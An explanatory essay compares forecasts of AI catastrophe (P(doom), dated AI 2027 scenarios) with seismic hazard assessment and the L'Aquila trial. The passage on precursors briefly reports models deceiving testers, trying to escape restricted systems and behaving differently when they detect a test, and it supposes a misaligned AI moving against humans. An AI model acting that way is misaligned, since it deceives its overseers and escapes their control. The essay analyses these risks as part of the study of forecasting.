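# AI catastrophe and earthquake hazard: replacing point predictions with probabilistic assessment

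## Predictions, forecasts and hazards

Seismic hazard assessment estimates how likely ground shaking of a given strength is at a given place over a given period. Engineers use the results to write building codes, and insurers use them to set premiums. No scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, according to the US Geological Survey's public information page *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. Nobody knows when the next large one will come, so seismologists publish probabilities instead. Official bodies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States also revise some of these probabilities as seismic activity changes. Leila Mizrahi of the Swiss Seismological Service described this practice, usually called operational earthquake forecasting, in Eos in 2024.

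Public discussion of AI catastrophe mostly consists of scenarios with dates and estimates of P(doom), a person's single probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. These estimates reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that drew over 110 million views, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

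Should AI risk researchers do what seismologists did, and stop trying to predict the event and instead estimate probabilities that change over time? No published work appears to make the whole comparison, so judgements about which parts of seismic practice carry over to AI are arguments rather than findings, unless they are attributed to a named source.

### Prediction and forecast

If an adviser tells the mayor of a town beside an active fault that an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more will strike within 20 kilometres of the town in the first week of March, the adviser has made a prediction. Saying instead that the chance of such an earthquake in that week is 1 in 10,000 would be a forecast.

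This strict division comes from *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of an international commission that the Italian government set up after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. The report defines a prediction as a deterministic statement that an earthquake will or will not occur in a particular region, time window and magnitude range. A forecast gives the probability of such an event, which must be above 0 and below 1, so an adviser who gave the mayor a 99% chance of an earthquake would still be forecasting.

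A single week can show a prediction to be wrong, either because the adviser raises the alarm and no earthquake comes or because an earthquake comes without an alarm. A quiet week proves almost nothing about a forecast of 1 in 10,000, which can only be tested over a long run of such forecasts, by checking whether earthquakes occur about as often as forecast. *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes*, from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN), compares earthquake forecasts to weather forecasts, in which a 60% chance of rain on Saturday is also a 40% chance of a dry day. A prediction must also be specific enough to fail. USGS gives the example of predicting a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days, which is so general that some earthquake will always fit it.

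The mayor could turn forecasts into predictions by choosing a threshold, say 1%, and ordering an evacuation whenever the weekly probability exceeds it. Jordan and colleagues point out that the probability of a large earthquake over a short period is always low, so a low threshold produces mostly false alarms, a high one misses most earthquakes, and no threshold in between avoids both problems. An alarm also leaves out information, since it looks the same whether the probability is 2% or 60%. They therefore regard the forecast as the more complete description for most decisions.

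They further divide forecasts by the information used. A time-independent forecast uses only the long-term rate of earthquakes, so the town would receive the same weekly figure year after year. A time-dependent forecast also uses current information, so the figure might jump after a magnitude 5 earthquake in the next valley. USGS generally reserves "forecast" for aftershocks over short windows and calls the long-term figures "earthquake probabilities", while the commission uses "forecast" for both.

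### Hazard and risk

The mayor cares more about an earthquake's effects on the town than about the earthquake itself. The commission defines seismic hazard as a forecast of how intense the shaking and its secondary effects, such as landslides, will be at a given site over a future period. Seismologists often express shaking as ground acceleration, in units of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. Suppose that over the next 50 years the town has a 40% chance of shaking above 0.1 g, a 10% chance of shaking above 0.25 g and a 2% chance of shaking above 0.5 g. A hazard curve plots these figures as a line, showing the probability of exceeding each level of severity in a fixed period. A hazard map shows one point from the hazard curve of each place in a country. The Italian map that Jordan and colleagues reproduce shows the acceleration that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years.

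Risk is the loss a community can expect from a hazard. It depends on exposure, meaning what is in harm's way, and vulnerability, meaning how easily it is damaged. An empty valley on the same fault as the town would have the same hazard but almost no risk. If the town has 1,000 old stone houses, half of them would collapse in shaking above 0.25 g, and the chance of such shaking over 50 years is 10%, then the expected loss from that level of shaking alone is 10% of 500 houses, or 50. Reinforcing the houses so that only one in ten would collapse reduces the expected loss to 10 without changing the hazard.

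Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. Even someone who knew the exact long-term rate of strong shaking could not say in which decade it would occur. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as doubt over whether that rate is once in 300 years or once in 900, and better data can reduce it.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

A figure such as "10% in 50 years" is based on a hazard rate, the expected number of events per unit of time given present knowledge. USGS explains that for most long-term estimates, seismologists take the average rate of past earthquakes and assume that it stays constant. If a fault has no recorded earthquakes, they can estimate how many years it takes to build up the slip that an earthquake of a certain size would release, and derive a yearly rate from that.

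The conversion takes a few steps. Call the yearly rate λ and the period *t* years, and cut the period into *n* short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of a quiet slice is 1 − λt/n. If the slices are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are quiet is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself *n* times, and as the slices grow shorter this product approaches exp(−λt). The probability of at least one event is what remains:

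P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

For the town, P is 0.10 and the time is 50 years, so exp(−50λ) = 0.90. Taking logarithms gives λ = 0.1054 / 50 = 0.00211 a year, or about one event every 475 years. Dividing 10% by 50 would give one every 500 years. The results differ because some 50-year periods have two or more events, but each such period is counted only once in the probability.

When engineers give strong shaking a 475-year return period, they mean that it has about a 0.2% chance of happening in any single year, not that it comes every 475 years. The chance of at least one event in 475 years is 63%, and the chance that the town goes 1,000 years without one is 12%. These figures assume a constant rate. If the rate changes, the formula uses the total of the rate over the whole period instead of rate × time. This matters for AI because the systems that create the hazard change from month to month.

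### Two kinds of point prediction in AI

People who object to "point predictions" about AI may mean either of two different things. One is the dated scenario, of which the best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes how AI would develop from mid-2025 onwards, with one ending in which the race between developers continues and another in which it slows. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Read literally, the scenario is a prediction, since it gives dates for specific developments.

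The writers' own view was a forecast. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human experts across the board), and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the mode. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Kokotajlo's median for a rapid AI-driven acceleration of AI progress had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

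*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, says several newspapers implied that the group had confidently predicted 2027. They then compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The estimates have still moved a good deal. By the group's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022, then back to 2030 in November 2025. A year later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred at under 4%.

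A forecast should change when new evidence arrives, so a revision is not in itself a flaw. A story with a single date can't show these revisions, which is a fair reason to keep it separate from the probability distribution behind it. These dates also mostly concern when a capability will arrive, and catastrophe would be a further step. According to Astral Codex Ten, a misaligned AI *could* move against humans as early as 2030.

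Under the commission's definitions, P(doom) is a forecast, although people also call it a point prediction. A figure of 10% is a probability between 0 and 1. It is a "point" only in the statistical sense that it is a single value, where a range or a curve would hold more information. Giving up prediction, as seismologists did, would therefore not rule out P(doom). The objection to it must be that it is an incomplete forecast.

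### What P(doom) leaves out

A P(doom) usually comes without a defined event, a time window, a scale of severity, stated conditions, a range, a rule for updating it or a way to test it. The following sections examine how seismologists supply each of these.

Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Estimates that run from Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% may therefore not all concern the same event. The technical term "existential catastrophe" is not much more precise. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys rival definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value, and says it is not completely clear what the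 notion amounts to. Jhrosenberg, who organises forecasts, recalls in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, interviewing experts and still struggling to write satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hubinger's statement is clearer than most because the death of all humans is a definite event.

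It also has a ten-year window, and the formula above shows how much the window matters. At a constant rate, which is unrealistic for AI but good enough for comparison, 10% in ten years is about one event in 95 years, while 10% by 2100 is about one in 700. Two people who both say "10%" can therefore imply rates that differ sevenfold without noticing. Some people set no time limit. Isaac King (2024) notes in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future.

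A P(doom) has a single threshold of severity, whereas the town's hazard curve covers shaking that cracks plaster as well as shaking that brings down houses. A P(doom) doesn't measure the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people, or 10 million, so two people could agree on the chance of extinction and disagree completely about the chances of less severe disasters.

Conditions matter more for AI forecasts than for earthquake forecasts, because governments and companies can change how dangerous AI becomes, whereas a mayor cannot alter a fault. A commenter on King's post argues that the probability of catastrophe might be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts, and that giving a figure without conditions makes the risk seem fixed. Stating a condition is not hard. Lifland and colleagues, for example, make their 2027 estimate conditional on there being no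 substantial deliberate slowdown.

A single figure also does not show how well supported the estimate is. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, has said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. According to Axios, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside the company hear it as they would a failure rate for an aircraft, and they cannot tell from the figure alone which is meant. A range, with an explanation of what produces it, would at least separate ignorance about AI from chance.

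People who give a P(doom) also don't normally say what would change it, or by how much. In a time-dependent earthquake forecast, the model specifies in advance how much an earthquake of a given size raises the probability of more. AI forecasters who estimate dates have come closer to this. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their estimates for the full automation of coding earlier and listed their reasons, including that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. They still set the size of the shift partly by judgement, but readers can check and dispute the reasons.

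Testing is the hardest part to supply. Ten years without extinction would be the more likely outcome whether the true chance was 1% or 40%, so survival would be weak evidence for one figure over the other, and after extinction nobody could score the forecast. The dated scenario is easier to test than P(doom). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% after more data had come in by July 2026. Their grades test the predicted speed of AI progress, but not the chance that such progress ends in catastrophe.

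## Why seismologists stopped predicting single earthquakes

In the 1970s many seismologists thought they would soon be able to predict earthquakes. A team at Columbia University had proposed that seismic waves slow down in the rock around a coming earthquake and return to normal speed just before it strikes. Jim Whitcomb, a seismologist at Caltech, saw such a slowdown near Los Angeles and suggested that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 should follow within a year, but none came. *Memories of the Future*, a book chapter on earthquake forecasting from Oregon State University, reports that other scientists who tested the theory found little correlation between wave speeds and later earthquakes.

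Whitcomb was looking for a diagnostic precursor, a signal that shows with high probability that a specific earthquake is about to occur. Jordan and colleagues reviewed decades of such searches and concluded that nobody had found one.

### Haicheng and Tangshan

The strongest case for prediction came from China. After an earthquake at Xingtai killed more than 8,000 people in 1966, Premier Zhou Enlai called for a national prediction programme, and thousands of volunteers began watching wells and animals to supplement the professionals' instruments. Early on 4 February 1975, seismographs recorded more than 500 small earthquakes near Haicheng. The provincial government issued an alert and urged people to move outdoors. At 7:36 that evening, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake destroyed or seriously damaged almost 90% of the city's buildings. USGS has called the prediction an extraordinary achievement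 and estimates that without it there might have been 100,000 casualties.

Early accounts claimed that very few people had died. Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997), in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, cite an official Chinese publication from 1988 that gives 1,328 deaths and 16,980 injuries. They also suspect that political pressure influenced the claims, since belief in prediction had become a test of party loyalty during the Cultural Revolution. The death toll was still low for such a large earthquake, but the official alert may not be the only reason. The small earthquakes had started more than a day earlier, and residents could feel many of them, so some probably left their homes without being told to. People near Kozáni in Greece did so in May 1995, when small shocks drove them outside before a magnitude 6.6 earthquake, and nobody died even though no official had warned them.

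On 28 July 1976 an earthquake struck Tangshan, about 350 kilometres from Haicheng, and killed at least 240,000 people. There were no foreshocks, and the same national programme gave no general warning. Chinese seismologists had further apparent successes at Songpan a month later and in south-western China in 1995, both after foreshocks. But Oregon State University notes that they also raised many false alarms and publicised few of them.

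Foreshocks are an unreliable basis for prediction because most large earthquakes don't have them. Jordan and colleagues report that only about 15% of mainshocks worldwide have a foreshock within one magnitude unit of their own size in the preceding ten days and within 75 kilometres. Seismologists also can't tell a foreshock from any other small earthquake until the larger one happens.

### Radon, electricity and animals

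Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rocks containing uranium. In laboratory tests, rock releases more radon as it fractures, so a rise in groundwater radon might be a sign that a fault is close to breaking. Interest in this idea grew after scientists found such a rise near the epicentre of a 1966 earthquake in Tashkent. A later compilation lists 125 radon changes linked to 86 earthquakes.

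The reported changes follow no consistent pattern. Jordan and colleagues found that they appeared anywhere from hours to months before an earthquake and up to about 1,000 kilometres away, often at a distant station while nearer ones recorded nothing. Only about 10% of observed radon anomalies preceded an earthquake, and decades of measurements in Iceland and along the San Andreas fault don't support radon as a diagnostic precursor. The technician Giampaolo Giuliani nevertheless used radon to issue predictions before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Researchers still collect reports of this kind, though *A global dataset of fluid-based pre-seismic anomalies in crustal environments* (2026) describes their validation as still debated.

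In Greece, the physicist Panayiotis Varotsos and two colleagues claimed to predict earthquakes from electrical signals in the ground. They took credit for predicting the Kozáni earthquake, although it struck well north of both places they had named and released about 1,000 times the energy they had predicted. Geller and colleagues say that some of the signals came from industry, and that Varotsos's group never stated its claims clearly enough for anyone to test them. Magnetic disturbances before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California and a 1993 earthquake in Guam once looked more convincing, but researchers later attributed them to solar activity or faulty sensors.

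Animals react to small foreshocks, and some may notice the weak first waves of a large earthquake seconds before the strong shaking. But the commission found no credible evidence that they sense anything before an earthquake that scientific instruments can't.

An international panel asked researchers to nominate their best candidates for earthquake precursors, and by 1994 it had assessed 40. It rejected 31, could not decide on four, and placed five on a preliminary list. Two of the five were changes in groundwater that scientists had seen only once.

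Many of these claims began with a known earthquake and worked backwards, which can make a weak signal look strong. Suppose that radon rises before nine in ten large earthquakes near a town, and also rises by chance in 1 in 100 ordinary weeks. If the chance of a large earthquake is 1 in 10,000 each week, a million weeks will contain about 100 earthquakes, 90 of them preceded by a radon rise. They will also contain about 10,000 radon rises that no earthquake follows. The probability that a large earthquake will follow a new rise is therefore 90 in about 10,090, or 0.9%. That is about 90 times the usual probability, but an alarm based on the signal would still be false more than 99% of the time.

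### The Parkfield experiment

Parkfield is a village on the San Andreas fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, argued that these were essentially the same earthquake repeating. In their model, stress built up at a steady rate until the fault failed, and then the process began again. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes each had a magnitude 5.1 foreshock 17 minutes before the main shock.

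The 1934 earthquake did not fit, since it came about ten years early. Bakun and Lindh proposed that an earlier foreshock had triggered it prematurely, left it out, and fitted a line through the other dates:

year = 1836.2 + 21.71 × n

Here *n* is the earthquake's place in the series. The line gives mid-1966 for the sixth earthquake, which is correct, and early 1988 for the seventh. The 95% confidence interval was 5.2 years either way, so they expected the next earthquake before 1993. Their model allowed for an occasional early earthquake but ruled out a late one.

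The Parkfield earthquake came on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the previous one and more than 11 years after the predicted window had closed. Scientists had already surrounded the fault with instruments to catch any warning signs. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, reported no obvious precursors and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. Bakun had also led the 1985 prediction.

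Under the commission's definitions, a statement with 95% confidence is a forecast, and a sound one can still miss 5% of the time. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, nevertheless reject the idea that the forecast was right but late. They say the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the one predicted, and that a simple model without any regular cycle would also have led people to expect a similar earthquake. Similar experiments in Japan's Tokai region and Turkey's Mudurnu Valley also missed their windows, and three misses out of three are hard to attribute to bad luck. The 5.2-year uncertainty at Parkfield was based only on how far past earthquakes had strayed from the line, and left out the possibility that the line itself was wrong.

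### How large earthquakes begin

Geller and colleagues offer a physical reason for these failures. They argue that a large earthquake could be predictable only if it came from an unusual state of the fault that scientists could recognise beforehand. But they think the Earth's crust is always close to failure, so any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one.

A rupture starts on a small patch of a fault and adds stress to the patches around it. If those are already close to breaking, they slip too and pass the stress on. Most ruptures soon stop at a patch that doesn't slip. Whether a rupture ends at magnitude 3 or magnitude 7 therefore depends on fine details of rock and stress over a large volume. Nobody can measure most of these details, so even a perfect record of how a rupture started would not be enough to predict its final size.

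Measurements at L'Aquila fit this account. Two strainmeters, which measure tiny deformations of rock, stood about 20 kilometres from the epicentre and recorded no precursor. Jordan and colleagues say any slip before the rupture must therefore have had less than 0.00005% of the main earthquake's seismic moment, a measure of its size. An earthquake with that moment would be about magnitude 2. Instruments near several large earthquakes in California and Japan gave similar results.

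The argument does not prove that prediction is impossible. The commission acknowledges that the largest ruptures relieve stress across a whole fault system, so the crust can't always be equally close to failure. A preparatory process could also be too small for current instruments to detect. Geller and colleagues reply that it makes no practical difference whether prediction is impossible or just extremely hard, because each failed attempt lowers the odds that the next will work.

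### The search since 1997

Wyss (1997) argued in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* that at least some earthquakes may be predictable, and compared Geller and colleagues to the experts of Columbus's day who thought nobody could reach India by sailing west. Many researchers are still looking for ways to predict earthquakes.

In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet combined GPS records from before many earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more to cancel out random noise and reveal any shared signal. The result suggested that large earthquakes begin with a period of slow, accelerating slip. Critics found that the signal disappears after correcting for noise common to neighbouring GPS stations. In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (2025), Bletery and Nocquet confirm this but argue that the correction may also remove real fault movement. They put the chance that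 common noise produced their signal well below 1%, but accept that their tests don't settle the matter. Even if the signal is real, it would have to be clear at a single fault before it could be used to warn anyone.

Several studies from 2026 look for patterns in small earthquakes and faint vibrations that precede large earthquakes. *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization* (Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues, 2026) used machine learning on the records of five large earthquakes and found distinctive clusters of small ones beforehand, but only where there was a preparatory phase. *Increasing High-frequency Seismic Radiation before Large Earthquakes* (Ben-Zion, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a rise in high-frequency vibrations over several years before earthquakes in California, Japan, Turkey and Taiwan. *Differences among preparatory processes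 preceding major earthquakes in Kamchatka, 2014-2025* (2026) reports that a measure of the regularity of seismic activity in Russia's far east fell to a minimum before all seven episodes of strong earthquakes there between 2014 and 2025, including one of magnitude 8.8.

As with radon, how often the measure reached a minimum and no earthquake followed matters just as much as its seven-out-of-seven record. A change that lasts for years also can't give the date of an earthquake, although it could justify a higher probability of one. The commission allowed that precursors might improve forecasts in this way. It found that some computer programs that look for patterns in past earthquakes had made a correct alarm two to four times as likely in tests on later earthquakes, though 30% to 70% of their alarms were false.

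An imperfect signal can still be useful if it is easy to act on. *Tiny tremors can’t always warn when fracking will trigger a bigger quake* (Gramling, 2026) describes a study of 70,000 earthquakes in which tiny tremors often preceded larger ones linked to fracking. The operator can respond by stopping the injection, an option that doesn't exist for natural earthquakes such as those on the San Andreas fault.

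### Why alarms fail

A mayor without a diagnostic precursor can only base alarms on a probability threshold. To see how badly that works, suppose that 1,000 towns each receive a forecast every week for 1,000 weeks, and that the probabilities are exactly right. That makes a million weekly forecasts:

- 980,000 forecasts of 0.005%, followed by 49 earthquakes
- 19,000 forecasts of 0.1%, followed by 19 earthquakes
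- 900 forecasts of 1%, followed by 9 earthquakes
- 100 forecasts of 5%, followed by 5 earthquakes

There are 82 earthquakes in all. The table shows what happens at each threshold.

| Raise an alarm at | Alarms | Earthquakes caught | False alarms (share of alarms) | Earthquakes missed (share of earthquakes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% or more | 100 | 5 | 95 (95%) | 77 (94%) |
| 1% or more | 1,000 | 14 | 986 (98.6%) | 68 (83%) |
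| 0.1% or more | 20,000 | 33 | 19,967 (99.8%) | 49 (60%) |
| 0.005% or more | 1,000,000 | 82 | 999,918 (99.99%) | 0 (0%) |

The highest threshold misses nearly every earthquake, and 95% of its alarms are still false. The lowest threshold catches every earthquake, but only by keeping all the towns on alert for 19 years. No other threshold would solve the problem, because the share of correct alarms equals the average forecast probability in the weeks with an alarm, which can't be higher than the highest forecast. If no forecast exceeds 5%, at least 95% of alarms will be false in the long run.

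The same arithmetic applies to AI catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% over ten years and the rate is constant, the chance in any one month is about 0.09%. Someone who predicts the month will almost certainly be wrong, even if the 10% is right. The rate may not be constant, and a date would be more useful if the probability rose to 50% in a particular month, but forecasters would need some way to know that it had risen.

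Capability milestones are different because they can be likely to occur in a particular year. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will pass a certain test by December, they can reasonably predict that it will. The commission's argument does not rule out such dated predictions.

### The record of dated AI forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

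Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By 2021, AI could match radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as finding cancer in mammograms, but hospitals still needed radiologists.

*AI 2027* has come closer on timing so far. Its writers graded their own scenario and found that a year of its progress took roughly 16 to 18 months in reality. They moved their dates later, then earlier again during 2026, after inferring a speed-up that their models had treated as very unlikely. The Parkfield earthquake also fell outside what its model expected, though it came later than forecast rather than sooner. One such surprise could be chance, but it is also a reason to suspect that the model's range was too narrow.

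### Does AI have a diagnostic precursor?

AI capability has useful leading indicators. Companies have to buy chips and build data centres before they can train much larger models, and the evaluator METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Forecasters can't get an exact date from these indicators, but they can use them to judge that a milestone is likely within a year or two. Nobody has been able to do that for an earthquake by measuring radon.

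The obvious candidates for precursors of an AI catastrophe are failures in safety tests, such as a model deceiving its testers or trying to escape a restricted computer system. Models have done both without a catastrophe following, so these failures are not diagnostic. They may be more like foreshocks, which raise the probability of a larger earthquake without showing that one is coming. Radon researchers could count how many anomalies preceded an earthquake, but AI researchers have no catastrophes to count, so they can't measure how much a failed test should raise the probability of one.

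AI researchers have better access to what they study than seismologists do. They can copy a model, run it thousands of times and examine its internal workings, while a fault lies kilometres underground. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a fault can't do.

### Capability and catastrophe

AI capability may be easier to forecast than an earthquake, because much of its progress comes from things people plan and measure, such as spending and computing power, and it arrives in many small steps. Forecasters can therefore discover their mistakes early. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast, and the error was visible before the scenario's main events were due, whereas the Parkfield forecast could not be checked in stages.

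The main reason to doubt forecasts of AI timing is how much they change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, for example, shifted by 40 years. If AI begins to speed up its own development, past trends may also become a poor guide just when they matter most. Seismologists are bad at predicting dates, but Jordan and colleagues say that with enough data they can forecast fairly well where large earthquakes will strike and how often. Overall, the timing of AI capability looks easier to forecast than the timing of an earthquake, but probably not easier than the long-term rate of earthquakes on a well-studied fault.

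The step from capability to catastrophe looks harder to predict. It depends on who controls an AI system, what the system does, whether safeguards hold and how governments respond. Like an earthquake rupture, a failure may stop at the next obstacle or keep spreading, and observers may not be able to tell which from how it starts.

Experts disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would almost certainly kill everyone. Those who think so object that a forecast of when such a system will arrive is already most of a forecast of catastrophe. A better objection is that people build the safeguards and can test them, so they may be able to estimate some parts of the risk directly. For example, a company can measure how often a filter fails to block instructions for making a weapon, but it can't measure in the same way whether someone would then build the weapon, or how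 many people it would kill.

Dated forecasts of AI capability are worth keeping if they come with probabilities and forecasters check them regularly, but a date adds little to a forecast of catastrophe. Seismologists who gave up predicting dates could still estimate a rate from centuries of earthquakes. AI researchers have no such record of catastrophes, so they will have to estimate the rate from its components.

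## The L'Aquila trial and the danger of reassurance

Someone who accepts that nobody can predict earthquakes can still make a prediction without meaning to, by telling people that no earthquake is coming. A senior Italian official did this in L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region, six days before the earthquake of 6 April 2009. Italy's highest court later upheld his conviction for manslaughter.

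### The week before the earthquake

Seismic activity around L'Aquila increased in January 2009. Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018) counts about 50 tremors that month, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Buildings cracked, and schools often closed as a precaution. Giampaolo Giuliani's radon-based earthquake predictions added to the alarm. Jordan and colleagues list at least two false alarms, on 17 February and 30 March, and found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

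On the morning of 30 March the region's civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more tremors, but a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck that afternoon. In *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, Imperiale and Vanclay (2019) use the trial documents to reconstruct what happened next. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, phoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection, and told her that her staff must never say such things about earthquakes. He said he was sending experts to L'Aquila for a meeting, which he called a "media move" to calm people down. He also told her the experts would say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and so the big earthquake would never come.

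Small earthquakes do not release enough energy to make a large one less likely, although many people believe they do. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases as much energy as roughly 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4. A hundred magnitude 4 earthquakes would release less than 4% of that energy. Earthquakes also tend to trigger further earthquakes, so a burst of tremors is a reason to raise the estimated probability of a large one.

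The meeting began at 6:30 pm on 31 March and lasted an hour. Most of the experts belonged to the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government on hazards. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes, that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger and that there had been little damage so far. Franco Barberi, who chaired the discussion, said the tremors had no predictive value, but that a big earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later and the only defence was to strengthen buildings and plan better. Stati thanked the experts for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

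Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, gave a television interview a few hours before the meeting. He said that the scientific community had told him there was "no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. He also suggested that people drink a glass of Montepulciano rather than worry. A press conference followed the meeting, but local and national media broadcast the interview instead.

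Families in L'Aquila traditionally left the house after a strong tremor in case a stronger one followed. Two more tremors came, one late on 5 April and one shortly after midnight, neither stronger than the one on 30 March. This time some people stayed indoors. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. and killed 309 people.

### What the prosecutors alleged

*The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* examines the judge's reasons, partly to correct many scientists' belief that the trial was about a failure to predict the earthquake.

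The trial court's written reasons, *Motivazione* (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012), reproduce the charge that De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers had caused death and injury through negligence. Prosecutors alleged that the seven had assessed the risk in an "approximate, generic and ineffective" way and had given officials and the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information about the tremors and how they might develop. The charge named more than 30 people who had died and five who had been injured, and alleged that these people had stayed indoors solely because of the defendants' conduct.

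The charge combined very different statements. One, made at the meeting, was that a shock as strong as the one in 1703 was improbable in the short term, although the experts could not rule it out absolutely. Another was De Bernardinis's claim on television that there was no danger. The prosecutors held all seven defendants responsible for both statements.

On 22 October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutor had requested. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the date, place or magnitude of the earthquake, but thought the experts could and should have assessed the risk. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, he also wrote that reassurance was the effect of the defendants' conduct, not part of it. In his view, their fault was to assess and describe the danger badly, which led to a false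 sense of safety.

The prosecution had a serious case. Risk depends on exposure and vulnerability as well as hazard, and several of the experts had known for years that many of L'Aquila's buildings were weak. They nevertheless spent most of the meeting on whether a strong earthquake was likely and almost none on what one would do to the town. Billi also blamed them for taking part uncritically in Bertolaso's "media operation", according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. Imperiale and Vanclay conclude that the meeting was a political stunt, pointing out that two of the experts phoned Bertolaso that evening to say it had gone "as instructed".

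The scientists replied that their statements at the meeting were correct. They had said that nobody could predict an earthquake, but had never ruled one out. Giulio Selvaggi, who directed the National Earthquake Centre, told the appeal court that he and his colleagues had shown a map that marked L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard. Their lawyers argued that they were not responsible for De Bernardinis's interview and that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did. Crispi also reports the criticism that Billi had conducted a "trial of science without science", because he appointed no independent experts to establish what the defendants could have known.

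### Why the courts cleared six and convicted one

In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two years. The trial judge had treated the seven as a group, but the appeal judges considered each person's statements and duties separately.

The judges found that the meeting had not been an official session of the commission, because too few members had attended and the Civil Protection Department had not called it in the usual way. The scientists were responsible for advising the Department, which was responsible for informing the public. Italian law required both bodies to prevent disasters but didn't specify how to assess a risk, so the judges asked only whether the scientists had used the best knowledge available. They found no evidence that a different assessment had been possible at the time. One of the scientists gave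 television interviews after the meeting, but he said only that earthquakes were unpredictable, and no witness recalled his words as a reason for staying indoors.

De Bernardinis was in a different position because he was a senior official with a duty to inform the public. He had made claims about seismology without being a seismologist and without waiting a few hours to hear from the experts. Nothing justified his statement that there was no danger, and the theory about discharging energy was false. At the press conference he did not correct himself, and he added that he expected no tremor stronger than the ones before it.

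Carelessness alone was not enough to convict him of manslaughter. The court also had to decide whether his words had contributed to each death, and it asked the same questions about each victim:

- Did this person hear the message and find it reassuring?
- Was it decisive in their choice to stay at home?
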